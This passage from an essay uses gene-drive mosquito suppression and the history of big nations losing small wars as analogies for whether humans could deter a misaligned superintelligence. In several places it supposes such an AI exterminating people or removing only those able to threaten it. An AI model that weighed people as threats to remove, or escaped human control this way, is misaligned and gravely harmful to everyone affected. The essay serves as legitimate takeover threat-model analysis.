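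The damage also gives people a reason to pay for eradication. Reuters' *U.S. confirms nation's first travel-associated human screwworm case* (2025) reported that the agriculture department estimated an outbreak could cost the Texas economy about $1.8 billion. That is three times the estimated cost of the new plant.

### Mosquitoes in cages

People have to keep releasing sterile insects until no wild ones remain, and often afterwards as a precaution. A gene drive could make removal much easier because it spreads by itself. A parent normally passes a given version of a gene to about half its offspring. A gene drive copies itself from one chromosome to its partner, so nearly all the offspring inherit it, even if it eventually destroys the population.

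*A CRISPR–Cas9 gene drive targeting doublesex causes complete population suppression* (Kyrou, Hammond and colleagues, 2018) describes a gene drive built for *Anopheles gambiae*, a mosquito that carries malaria. The drive disrupts a gene that females need to develop normally. Females with two copies of the drive can't bite or lay eggs, while males stay fertile and spread it. Males with one copy passed it to about 96 per cent of their offspring, and females with one copy to more than 99 per cent.

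The researchers put 150 males carrying the drive into each of two cages with 450 ordinary mosquitoes. In one cage, every mosquito carried the drive by the seventh generation, and the eighth produced no eggs. The population in the other cage collapsed in the twelfth generation. *Gene-drive suppression of mosquito populations in large cages* later reported that populations also collapsed within a year in bigger cages, where the mosquitoes could feed and breed more naturally.

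The mosquitoes might still evolve a defence. An earlier gene drive against the same species stopped spreading because resistant mosquitoes appeared by the second generation. Kyrou and colleagues saw no sign of useful resistance to their drive, but they warn that it could develop in larger populations over longer periods. A wild population contains far more mosquitoes than a cage of several hundred, so there are far more chances for a helpful mutation.

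Nobody has released a gene-drive mosquito into the wild. Target Malaria, a research consortium working on the technology, hopes to begin field trials in Africa by 2030. Technical uncertainty is only one reason for the delay. Burkina Faso suspended the consortium's work in August 2025 and later ended it, citing concerns that included biosafety and the country's control over its own science. Dialogue Earth's *Uganda weighs a radical malaria fix* points out that nobody could recall the altered genes after a release, and that they might cross borders.

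Even a misaligned AI that didn't care about consent or national borders could have a selfish reason to be cautious about an irreversible act if it might lose something as a result. That caution would protect people only while the AI was unsure what would happen. Experiments and better predictions could remove the uncertainty, as the larger cages are meant to do for mosquitoes.

Even without these restraints, humans probably wouldn't try to kill every mosquito. The researchers are targeting the four species that transmit most malaria in Africa, according to News Ghana's *Gene-Modified Males Could Collapse Malaria Mosquito Populations*, and other species might take over their role in nature. An AI might similarly remove only the people who could carry out a threat and ignore the rest. This would be better than extermination but would leave the survivors without a deterrent.

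### Why large countries lose small wars

Wars better support the idea of a small threat, because the weaker side can stop fighting once the stronger side gives it what it wants. *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars* (Mack, 1975) begins with Indochina, which France controlled for more than sixty years with a local army of only 15,000. By 1954, France had nearly 200,000 soldiers there and still had to concede defeat. The United States later sent 500,000 soldiers to Vietnam and also eventually withdrew.

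The Vietnamese could not invade France or the United States, so they could never defeat either country outright. But the survival of their cause and control of their country were at stake, while for their opponents the war was one concern among many. The 500,000 American soldiers made up less than a quarter of 1 per cent of the American population. In principle, the United States could have sent many more. It didn't because it had other uses for the money and people, and committing them to the war became harder to justify as casualties and taxes rose.

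Mack argues that the insurgents' attacks mattered mainly through their political effects. At Dien Bien Phu in 1954, France lost only about 3 per cent of its troops in Indochina, but the defeat destroyed the government's ability to continue the war. In Algeria, the French army broke the rebels' organisation in Algiers, partly through torture. That success helped turn people in France against the war, and France left within about four years.

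In the earlier model's terms, *h* was larger than *g* for the stronger side, and *q*, its chance of removing the threat, was low. The insurgents kept *q* low by refusing to fight on their opponents' terms and by hiding in forests, mountains and cities, or among people who supported them. They could then win by surviving, which Henry Kissinger summarized in 1969 as "The guerrilla wins if he does not lose" (quoted in Mack).

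In *How the Weak Win Wars*, Arreguin-Toft examined 200 conflicts between 1800 and 2003 in which one side was at least five times as powerful as the other. He measured power by multiplying population by the size of the armed forces, and halved the stronger side's total because large states usually have commitments elsewhere. The weaker side won 28.5 per cent of these wars, and its share of victories rose from each fifty-year period to the next.

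| Period | Number of wars | Won by the weaker side |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 34 | 11.8% |
| 1850–1899 | 78 | 20.5% |
| 1900–1949 | 43 | 34.9% |
| 1950–1999 | 43 | 51.2% |

Arreguin-Toft accepts that Mack's theory explains well why strong countries lose, but says it can't explain why they lose more often than they used to. The weaker side presumably cared more about the outcome in 1820 too. His own view is that how the two sides' strategies interact matters more than how much power each starts with. He also considers the spread of modern small arms after the Second World War and the possibility that democracies are more squeamish, though he finds problems with the second idea.

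The table would be a poor way to estimate humanity's chances against a superintelligence. Arreguin-Toft counts only wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths a year, which leaves out weak parties that surrendered at once or never dared to resist. His measure of power also doesn't include technology directly. A superintelligence might have no population or army in the usual sense but still have far better weapons and intelligence-gathering than any great power in the table.

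### What an AI would have to share with France

The insurgents' threat was conditional, as a threat meant to deter an AI must be. Vietnamese forces did not follow the French home, so the harm ended when France withdrew. France could also leave Vietnam without losing its own territory. An AI that had spread through the solar system might be able to give up the Earth just as easily.

An AI confined to the Earth would have more in common with the European settlers in Algeria, some of whom continued a terrorist campaign even after most people in France had accepted independence. The French army's last task in the war was to hunt these settlers down. They considered nowhere else home, so the harm that persuaded voters in France to give up Algeria did not persuade them. A threat that would later be enough to make an AI leave people alone might therefore fail in its first years, when the AI still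 needed the Earth.

The great powers also needed the cooperation of their own soldiers and citizens. By the last years of the Vietnam War, American troops were deserting and mutinying, and some murdered officers who sent them on dangerous patrols. A superintelligence could send machines that don't fear death. If all its copies shared one goal, it wouldn't face a peace movement either. But several AIs with different goals might disagree about spending resources on a war with humans. Mack thinks such disputes arise even in dictatorships, mostly within the ruling elite.

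Moral objections restrained some of these powers, but only to a limited extent. Mack observes that the bombing of civilians in Vietnam provoked widespread protest in the United States, whereas the deliberate bombing of German cities in the Second World War caused no such outrage in Britain. In his view, the reactions differed mainly because Britons, unlike Americans during the Vietnam War, believed they were fighting for survival.

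This supports keeping a threat small. A threat that could destroy an AI would give it a reason to treat the dispute as a fight for survival and put every resource into winning, while one that would only slow it down leaves the dispute as one concern among many. Even so, a misaligned AI with no moral objection to exterminating people might do so over a minor concern if it were easy enough.

France and the United States also became more powerful during the twentieth century, but most of that power did little to help them find guerrillas in a forest. An AI's growing abilities might help it find people, since constant surveillance would leave them few places to hide.

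Guerrillas can also win by continuing until their opponents tire of the war, and a patient AI might not tire.
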